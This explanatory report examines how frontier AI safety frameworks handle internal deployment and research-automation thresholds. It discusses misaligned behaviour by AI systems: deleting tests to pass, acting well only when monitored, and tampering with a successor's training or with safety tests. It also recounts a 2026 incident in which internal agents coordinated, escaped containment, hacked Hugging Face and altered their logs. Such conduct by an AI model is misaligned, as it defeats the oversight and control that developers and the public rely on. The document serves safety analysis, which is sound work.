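# Why AI research-automation thresholds trigger duties for internal deployment

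## What are internal deployment and capability thresholds?

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models says in advance which model abilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which new duties begin. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, whether or not the public can also use the model. External deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. Developers have mostly attached duties about external deployment to models that could help a stranger make a biological weapon, but for models that could take over AI research, they have often added duties about internal deployment as well.

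### From training to release

A model is made in a training run, in which computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and carries out tasks. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, or retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. During and after training, staff test the model on set problems, using its answers only to learn what it can do and how it misbehaves. Internal deployment starts when staff use the model's output in their work, for example by merging code it wrote or acting on its results.

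In a hypothetical case, a company trains a coding agent, a model that can read a large body of software, write and run programs, and work for hours without human input. In March, testers give it several hundred programming problems in an isolated environment and grade its answers. At the start of April, two hundred of the company's engineers get access. They use it to fix bugs in the software that runs training jobs, and soon it is also launching experiments for the next model. Customers get access at the end of May. For about eight weeks, only people inside the company can use the agent, but it is already changing software in active use and has real permissions on the company's systems. If every safety check in the company's framework is due at customer launch, none of them covers those eight weeks.

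Testing and internal deployment overlap in practice, since engineers who try an agent on real bugs also learn how good it is. Internal deployment also continues after launch, when staff keep using the model or have already moved to a stronger one that customers have not seen. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which collected safety practices in October ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit, says a dangerous system could do harm without being released if it leaks, is stolen, or "causes harm during internal deployment".

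### The threshold as an if-then rule

Most of a safety framework boils down to if-then rules, and biology makes the easiest example. The reasoning starts from a threat model, a plausible route from a model's abilities to severe harm: say, someone with a little scientific training makes and releases a pathogen that they could not have made without the model. From there the developer works back to a threshold, the ability without which that route stays closed. Anthropic once set it at significant help to people with roughly an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining such a weapon and using it, in a version of its policy that appears among the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

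The developer then runs an evaluation, which tests whether the model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must have a safeguard in place. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a check on who the customers are, or stronger security for the model's weights.

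The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. A developer could set the threshold by the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to build a risky model. Or it could limit the risk itself, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk limit would come closest to what people care about, but frontier AI lacks aviation's long record of failures to estimate from. Capability is a middle option, more closely tied to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk.

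The Forum conceded that a threshold of this kind can miss how people will use a system after deployment. This matters for internal use because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen can already do so when only the company's engineers have access to it. The threshold alone doesn't specify when in the model's life the safeguard must be ready or which users it must cover, so whoever writes the framework has to decide both separately.

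Developers fix all this in advance, the Forum said, because some safeguards take a long time to build and because a company that decides case by case, with a finished model in hand, will find it harder to weigh benefits against risks. The British officials advised basing each threshold on observations specific enough that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. They also advised setting a cautious threshold below the dangerous one, so that the safeguards are in place before a model passes the dangerous one. They doubted that anyone could yet write tests that reliably catch every risk.

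When tests are inconclusive, a developer may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a particular deployment is acceptable. (Anthropic's earlier policy called its version an affirmative case.) In a safety case for releasing a model with biological knowledge, the developer might argue that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests and that it would catch the rest in time. A safety case for internal use has to address what the model can access on the company's systems and who would notice if it did something it shouldn't.

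### Three kinds of duty

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, on METR's count, and most of the duties in them fall under security, deployment or development.

Security controls are measures to prevent theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights. Eleven of the twelve companies had them. They have to be in place as soon as dangerous weights exist, because someone could steal the weights before launch and run the model without the developer's filters. This applies whatever makes the model dangerous, whether it is skill in biology, hacking or research.

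Conditions on deployment are the safeguards that a company must have ready before people may use the model. All twelve companies had some, and nine also committed to hold a deployment back if the safeguards were not good enough. A rule against deployment without safeguards is far stricter if "deployment" includes giving the company's own engineers access, rather than only the launch. METR described these safeguards as measures to prevent unauthorised use of a model's dangerous abilities, which fits a product with customers better than an agent that engineers are authorised to use.

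Limits on further development are commitments to stop developing a model, for instance by halting a training run, until its safeguards are adequate. Eight companies had made such a commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, required safeguards during development for models at its highest level of danger, whether or not the company planned to release them.

Security controls keep a model's weights from getting out, but they don't limit what employees ask the model or what it does with the permissions they give it. A company can protect the weights of a model with dangerous biological knowledge as tightly as it knows how and still let every employee query the model from the day training ends. When a developer says that all its dangerous models carry safeguards "from development onwards", those safeguards may be only security controls.

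### Misuse, misalignment and automated research

Misuse is harm caused by a person who uses a model for a dangerous purpose. Insider misuse is misuse by the developer's own employees, contractors or leaders, and it can start as soon as they can use the model. People usually picture misuse by an outsider, such as a terrorist with an account, which can start only when outsiders get access.

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. A mild case would be a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests. The severe case, which some developers evaluate under the name deceptive alignment, is a model that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring and pursues other aims the rest of the time. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and access to the model, but a misaligned model can do damage without anyone intending harm if it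 has enough access itself. Engineers who want an agent to do work for them have a strong reason to give it that access.

Automated AI research, in which models do the work of making better models, is different in kind because it is an ability rather than a way of causing harm. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, breaks that work into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one. METR described the threat as models that speed up AI development by automating research at the level of a human expert. According to its table, six of the twelve companies covered that threat in some form, Microsoft as part of a broader category of advanced autonomy. Unlike help with a pathogen, this is something the companies are trying to build. It saves them time and money every day they use it, and they use it mostly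 internally.

### How much of the work models already do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing by the Chinese financial site 金融界. The share was 80% in June, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The volume of code has changed more than Claude's share of it, with the average engineer contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

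Code output is a poor measure of research, though, because a company can produce 45 times as much code without learning 45 times as much. So in September Anthropic began publishing an estimate of who does the research and development itself, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 4, a model does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. (Reuters gave the starting point as 1% in March.) Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

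To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The exact 26% figure therefore depends on how one model distinguishes leading from collaborating, which is hard even for a person. The rise from almost nothing in half a year is harder to explain by that ambiguity.

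In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL. An automatic monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews completed actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reported. All of this is internal deployment, and it continues whether or not Anthropic is launching anything new.

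People still choose what to work on. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, states that Claude can match or beat skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in judging which goals are worth pursuing. The essay identifies this judgement as the gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor. This gap appears to be shrinking. The Next Web reported that in an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

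METR has since studied the effect from outside Anthropic, with about eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI's own help explained much of the difference. They could rule out growth in computing power as the cause, but were less sure that the doubling extends to messier work that is hard to grade automatically. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning.

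### The puzzle

The same general-purpose model that writes a developer's training code may also be able to provide dangerous information about pathogens, and thousands of copies of it run on the company's systems long before or after any launch. Yet developers have often set no conditions on their own staff's use of a model because of its biological knowledge, and have raised the question of internal use only when the model became good at research. Why should research ability raise that question when other abilities do not? An employee could misuse biological knowledge as well as a customer could, and a misaligned model that is good at hacking would seem at least as alarming inside the company as one that is good at designing experiments.

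## Why would automated AI research be most dangerous inside the company that builds it?

Skill at AI research has little effect without the means to test ideas. Testing an idea for a better training method takes a large computing cluster, the code that runs training jobs, and knowledge of what earlier experiments found, much of which companies never publish. Outsiders can at least estimate the computing power. According to a figure cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public product.

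A developer's employees can have far more access to its models than most customers do. Customers get a model's answers through a restricted service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how an employee may get a version that complies with any request, permission to edit experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google generally allows for outsiders who try much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It sees less need to do so for AI research, because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that work than it does.

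The developer can also run far more copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates how many. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. On one research benchmark, models produced about half a million tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Frontier companies now employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost no more to run than today's and that the company would use its whole capacity for running models.

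If these premises hold, research ability has its largest effect in the developer's hands, starting on the first day of internal use, regardless of when or whether the system is released. Faster research could also do good, such as bringing forward new medicines, so the argument needs an account of how it could cause harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two ways. A company could lose control by applying a misaligned system to its own research, or a small group could accumulate power without anyone detecting it. Chan and colleagues add a third, in which progress goes too fast for everyone else to keep up.

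### When new abilities outrun the checks on them

Faster research can be a problem even if nobody intends harm. If models take over research, the next generation arrives sooner, with abilities in hacking or biology that the company had not expected for another year or two. Evaluators then have less time to find those abilities, and the people who build defences have less time to prepare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold on automated research partly because faster AI progress could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly.

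Suppose a company produces a new generation of AI models every six months and needs six weeks to test each one properly. If research went ten times faster, a new generation would be ready about every eighteen days, and two successors would be in use inside the company before it finished testing the first.

Automated AI research causes harm only if the speed-up is large and the checks don't speed up with it. Whether the checks can keep up depends on the field. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in cybersecurity. Defence is harder to speed up in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. AI could also accelerate safety research, but only if companies use their computing power for it.

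A check at release tests one finished model but doesn't slow development, and the model being tested may already be helping to build the next one. Still, a strict release check would prevent a good deal of the harm on this route. Outsiders can't misuse a model that nobody has released or stolen, so a company that held its models back until defences were ready would give society much of the time it needs. The check would not prevent theft or accidents inside the company. It also would not warn people outside, who would be preparing for the models they could see, which might be several generations old. The speed problem is therefore a better argument for disclosing internal progress, and perhaps for limiting its pace, than for filtering what employees may ask the models.

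### A model that works on its own successor

In the second route, a misaligned model helps to train its successor. While preparing training data, writing training code or grading the new model's answers, it makes a small change that favours its own aim. For example, it might drop the examples that would have trained that aim out of the successor. Reviewers miss the change, and the successor inherits the aim, performs well and gets more access than its predecessor had. Alternatively, the model tampers with a safety test it helped to write or run, so that the test produces a reassuring result.

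This chain is demanding because the model has to keep the same aim across many separate tasks, hide what it is doing, have permission to touch something important, and get past both the human reviewers and any automatic monitor. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI that bears on some of these steps. Roughly 1,200 internal agents were working on hacking tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. These agents were taking a test, not doing the company's research, and Chan and colleagues mention no interference with a successor's training. The incident is good evidence that agents inside a company can get round containment and try to hide what they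 did, but the idea that one would go on to shape its successor still rests on argument.

If a model tampered with its successor, a check at release would come too late because testers would be examining the damaged successor, possibly with tools and analysis that the earlier model had produced. Anthropic's policy says that once models do much of the research behind risk assessments, the company must consider that they may have manipulated much of the key evidence. Kwon and Casper write that an internal system may be able to call on other systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs that change how later systems behave. They argue that no single checkpoint catches the combined risk.

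An AI's access can matter more than its research skill. A mediocre AI programmer with permission to edit training data could do more damage than a brilliant one that can only answer questions in a chat window. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. It doesn't mention research skill. Google likewise has a threshold below its research thresholds, called a Tracked Capability Level, for models that know enough about their situation and are stealthy enough that the company can't rule out their significantly undermining human control.

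A model's research ability does matter indirectly, because people give more permissions to a model that is good at the work and gradually stop reading everything it produces. Google DeepMind relied on this connection when it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) cites both the potential of such models for "undirected action" and the likelihood that developers would build them into their own processes. But a company can give a model access long before the model could replace a research team, and a threshold for research ability would then also come too late.

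### A lead that nobody outside can see

The third danger comes from people who have a model that does exactly what they want. One company automates its research first and keeps quiet about it. Its models improve, the improved models do more research, and a lead of a few months becomes too large for rivals to close. Whoever controls the company, or the state that controls it, can then use models that no one else has against competitors, regulators or other countries. (The people in control may be the company's own leaders, which is a problem in its own right.)

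Chan and colleagues argue that ordinary safeguards might fail because courts, markets, rival states and the branches of a government restrain one another only while none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. Rivals expecting this might threaten or attack it first, so even a lead that nobody intends to abuse could be destabilising.

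For any of this to happen, the lead must grow faster than others can copy it, the people who hold it must be willing to use it, and better software must translate into power without years of building factories or weapons. Copying is quick at the moment. Openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. But if the delay stayed at four months while the leader's research went ten times faster, the followers would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace. And nothing obliges a secretive company to publish what its competitors now learn from.

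If a company's advantage comes from keeping a model private, releasing the model would give some of that advantage away, so a check required only before release might never apply. Kwon and Casper point out that a public product generates user complaints, press coverage and independent testing, while outsiders learn about internal use only what the company decides to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data. They argue that the public would have reason to care about unreleased models even if every model on sale were safe, because internal use shapes which models come next and how soon.

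### Would automated research speed itself up?

The first and third dangers get much worse if each model builds a better successor faster than the last one did. The second doesn't depend on this acceleration, since a model can tamper with training at any pace of research.

The best-known version of the idea is the software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only because the software keeps improving. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, makes the case for this idea. Better software means more and better automated researchers, who then improve the software again. Diminishing returns work against this, because people find the easy improvements first. To see which force was stronger, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with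 how fast the number of researchers had grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a fixed standard fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown across several fields.

Chan and colleagues put the same contest into an equation from the economics of innovation:

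dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once models do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

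Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields, Chan and colleagues used 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

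That result depends on uncertain estimates. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r extends well below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, even though some of them would be expected to duplicate each other's work. Rapid growth in computing power over the same period may explain this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high for a world where the supply of chips is fixed. Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, for instance, and a few brilliant researchers may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

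The strongest objection is that a million automated researchers sharing one cluster may spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, extra labour can largely make up for scarce computing power. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of the experiments that frontier AI models require. In that model, labour can hardly replace computing power, so progress would need proportionally more of both.

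How much computing power limits automated research then depends on whether researchers can learn what works in a very large model by testing small ones. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that experiments need, as they have in the past. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, greater efficiency doesn't remove the bottleneck, because those runs grow by the same factor. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody has shown how large a model this works for, and the companies that could find out have not published the data.

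Training time also limits how fast AI research can go, because a frontier training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. A company can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, or by finding methods that need less training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that self-improvement might stall because good feedback and evaluation cannot grow fast enough, and that physical work, such as making better chips, can only be sped up so much.

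Tasks that only people can do also slow progress. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research consists of many complementary tasks, so doing more of one does not make up for doing too little of another. Making models cheaper to run supplies more labour for the tasks they can already do, but only more capable models reduce the share that still needs a person. The paper leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so even its favourable cases are incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues show how a burst of progress could stall for a similar reason. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI improves one until it needs almost none. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and it will not improve further until someone improves the other process.

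Their paper also gives the most direct estimate of where things stand now. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms gain from extra research effort, how much research effort gains from more capable models, and how much capability gains from better algorithms. If the product is greater than 1, progress can accelerate without more staff or chips. They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, a one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

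On that estimate, AI progress in 2026 is not yet self-sustaining, though the loop is getting stronger. The margin of error is wide because engineers' reports are unreliable and companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending. The inputs are also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% figure does not contradict the estimates of r above 1, because those estimates concern a future in which models do all the research.

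The acceleration could also be narrower. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that models might improve quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and more slowly at the rest. The effect on the economy might then be small. That would be less reassuring inside an AI company, because success at breaking into a computer system is also easy to check, so models might improve quickly at that too.

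The case for internal duties doesn't depend on an explosion, and none of the models settles whether one will happen. The doubled pace of improvement that METR estimated at Anthropic is already enough to make a slow evaluation out of date. The extreme scenario of a permanent lead depends much more on r staying above 1 while computing power is fixed.

### Who else could use such a model?

The case for rapid feedback is hard to reconcile with the premise that only the developer can exploit a research model. If progress requires enormous experiments, the developer keeps its advantage, but the feedback is weak. If small experiments are enough, the feedback is strong, but a university or a small company could run them too. The developer would still have far more automated researchers, because it has more chips to run them on. Yet on Chan and colleagues' central estimate, an organisation with one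 ten-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity for running models could run the equivalent of about 2,000 expert researchers, roughly the staff of a large laboratory today.

Rival AI companies and some governments have enough computing power to use a model that its developer had released or that they had stolen. Google expects AI research to speed up more from models built into a company's workflows than from any model alone, so a thief would get only part of the benefit. Google is far more worried about its higher research threshold, where a model could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. It warns that anyone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to such a model could soon reach abilities much more powerful than those in its other thresholds, so it recommends stronger protection for the weights at this level than for those of models that could help with biological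 or cyber attacks.

Releasing the model would therefore reduce the developer's lead but also spread the danger. If several companies had an automated researcher, no single one could dominate the others as easily, but all of them might speed up their research at once and leave evaluators even further behind. The developer's computing power and unpublished methods are reasons to have safeguards ready before its own staff use such a model, but they are no reason to think the model is safe to sell.

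## How did research automation become a threshold between 2023 and 2025?

When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in late 2023, neither company had a separate threshold for automated AI research. Apart from misuse by people, they worried mainly about autonomy, a model's ability to act for long stretches without human direction. In the worst case, a model would copy itself onto other computers, earn enough money to keep running and resist attempts to shut it down. By September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a separate threshold for automated AI research, and none still required new safeguards just because a model could copy itself.

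### A model that copies itself

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) named two sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication". The second meant that a capable model might spread and act against its designers' wishes even if nobody meant to misuse it. Anthropic graded its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of an ability to replicate.

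Anthropic tested for those signs with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It designed them in consultation with ARC Evals, which later became METR. In one of the five examples, the model had to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, that would keep running after the evaluators switched off the computers where it started. In another, the model had to build a fake version of Anthropic's service at a misspelt web address and steal the access keys of customers who mistyped. Each attempt had a budget of about $1,000, roughly what Anthropic estimated eight hours of an expert's time would cost. A model passed a task if it succeeded in one in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The closest any example came to AI research was retraining a small public model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday.

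Under this policy, Anthropic had rules for internal use before it had a research threshold. Its ASL-3 conditions applied to internal and external use alike, whichever ability had made the model dangerous, even if that was only biological knowledge. The company promised to log its own staff's prompts to an ASL-3 model and the model's responses, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world. This differs from the later pattern, in which research thresholds govern internal use and biological ones govern release.

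Automated research appeared only in Anthropic's tentative sketch of ASL-4, as an ability that would make a model's weights "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". The concern there was theft of the weights, not what the model might do while working for Anthropic. But the same sketch proposed automatically checking all internal use for attempts to change training runs, which is close to the later concern that a model might tamper with its successor.

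Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave AI research more prominence. It grouped research with replication in a category called "model autonomy", which had four levels. A model would reach the highest level, Critical, if it could do any one of three things: survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, copy its own weights out past existing security, or do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI included replication because people would find a model that could do it very difficult to control. It included research because such a model could set off an intelligence explosion, with gains arriving faster than people could anticipate or react to.

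OpenAI would not deploy a model if its risk after safeguards was above Medium, and would not develop it further if that risk was above High. A model at High autonomy, which could do open-ended machine-learning work on a company's production code, could not go to customers until safeguards had lowered its risk. But OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact, so the deployment rule did not cover its own researchers, who had the most use for that ability.

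### Research gets a threshold of its own

In May 2024 Google published the first version of its framework, which put autonomy and machine-learning research in separate domains. A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. It would reach the lower of two research thresholds if it could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It would reach the higher one if it could automate all of that research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

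Google still described both domains in terms of misuse. A bad actor could use a self-copying model to run large-scale harmful operations, or use a research model to build its own cutting-edge AI system. Google left to future work the possibility that a model might itself act against people. Its list of possible safeguards included monitoring large internal deployments and, at the strictest level, tightly restricting internal use. But Google called the list illustrative and did not say which safeguards each threshold would require.

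Within days, a critic on an online forum pointed out that the document left unclear whether "deployment" included use inside the company. Ordinary usage and the emphasis on misuse suggested that it didn't, but the research thresholds implied otherwise, since much of the danger might come from a laboratory that used AI to develop AI. A Google DeepMind staff member replied that deployment meant external deployment unless the document stated otherwise, but that the research thresholds and many of the others would require thought about internal deployment.

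The critic still objected that the safeguard for internal use seemed aimed at employees who might misuse the model. The critic was more worried about a model scheming and escaping while doing the company's own AI development. The staff member agreed that the deployment safeguards covered only misuse, and explained that the team had started with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.

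This was one employee's comment rather than a company statement, but it gives a plainer reason than the framework did. Google DeepMind had put off the problem of using misaligned models internally, without concluding that it was safe. The employee also did not treat research as the only ability that mattered inside the company, which makes the narrower rule Google adopted later harder to explain.

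Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, and replication stopped triggering ASL-3 safeguards. The company replaced that threshold with one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had adopted the replication threshold to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and it now believed that the abilities this threshold covered did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic focused on research ability because it could lead to advances too rapid and unpredictable for the company to evaluate, and might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

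Anthropic kept the old level of difficulty as a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours would now prompt further testing, and Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security ready, or nearly ready, when a model reached that point. The 2023 policy would have required the full ASL-3 safeguards, including monitoring of internal use, for a model that succeeded at tasks of that length. The new research threshold was deliberately higher than the checkpoint, since Anthropic treated failure at the checkpoint as enough to show that a model was below the threshold.

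A sceptic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it. The company's explanation that the old threshold was provisional is also believable, because in 2023 it had called the five tasks placeholders. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it had replaced those tasks in its own testing before the rewrite, even though the old text could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Whatever the motive, the rewrite delayed the point at which autonomy alone would oblige the company to act.

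The research threshold also came with a new kind of duty. Besides stronger security, Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case that models did not pose a danger by pursuing misaligned goals. Its biological threshold required no such case, but it did require protection against misuse, which for internal use meant access controls and monitoring.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5 was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic now quantified. It estimated that computing power for training leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after training were worth about another threefold. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 35-fold a year. Anthropic set the AI R&D-5 threshold at two years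 of such progress in one, which is 35 × 35, or about a thousandfold.

Anthropic said it split the threshold to clarify which abilities needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. In October 2024, the company had expected the combined threshold to require security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. After March 2025, it required this only for AI R&D-5. AI R&D-4 needed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects against thieves without state backing, but the affirmative case about misalignment was now a firm requirement.

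A month later, OpenAI broke up the autonomy category in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the changes as the first since the framework's launch. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would set thresholds only for abilities whose risks were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. AI self-improvement qualified, as did biological and chemical abilities and cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", which OpenAI would study without setting thresholds.

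OpenAI explained, in a passage that METR reproduces, that some abilities in the research categories were not yet understood well enough to measure rigorously, while others did no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other dangers. It did not specify which reason applied to replication. The change mattered because, under the old framework, the ability to replicate in the wild was enough on its own to make a model Critical. OpenAI also justified the revision by pointing to systems that were "increasingly agentic", which is odd because the revision lowered the status of long-range autonomy. OpenAI probably ranked the categories partly by how well it could test for them.

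### Danger before release

Having a separate research threshold did not determine when the safeguards had to be ready. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that companies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, had focused too much on testing before public release. Such testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, employees may misuse it in secret, or an agent with unintended goals may sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers.

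METR compared AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands precautions long before anyone uses the product. It asked companies to test for dangerous abilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to monitor that use and disclose how they would handle risks from models the public had not seen, with stronger protection for whistleblowers so that outsiders could trust the disclosures. METR still considered tests before release necessary to guard against outside criminals.

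The argument is persuasive about timing, but it applies to much more than research automation. METR mentioned models that could automate AI research and models that could build advanced bioweapons in the same sentence, and asked for early precautions against both. Its reasoning therefore also supports internal duties at a biological threshold. The argument may help explain why companies started to write rules for internal use, but not why they tied those rules to research automation.

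Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still treated research models chiefly as a proliferation risk. It recommended particularly high security for them because their uncontrolled spread could make it hard for society to manage the pace of AI development. It also introduced safety cases for models that reached a misuse threshold, but required approval only before general release.

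In the same revision, Google DeepMind introduced its first measures against deceptive alignment. It proposed to detect when a model could reason well enough to undermine human control, and then to monitor the model automatically. These measures were not tied to the research thresholds. Google DeepMind had also removed the old autonomy domain, as METR's March 2025 comparison shows, but its announcement did not mention this.

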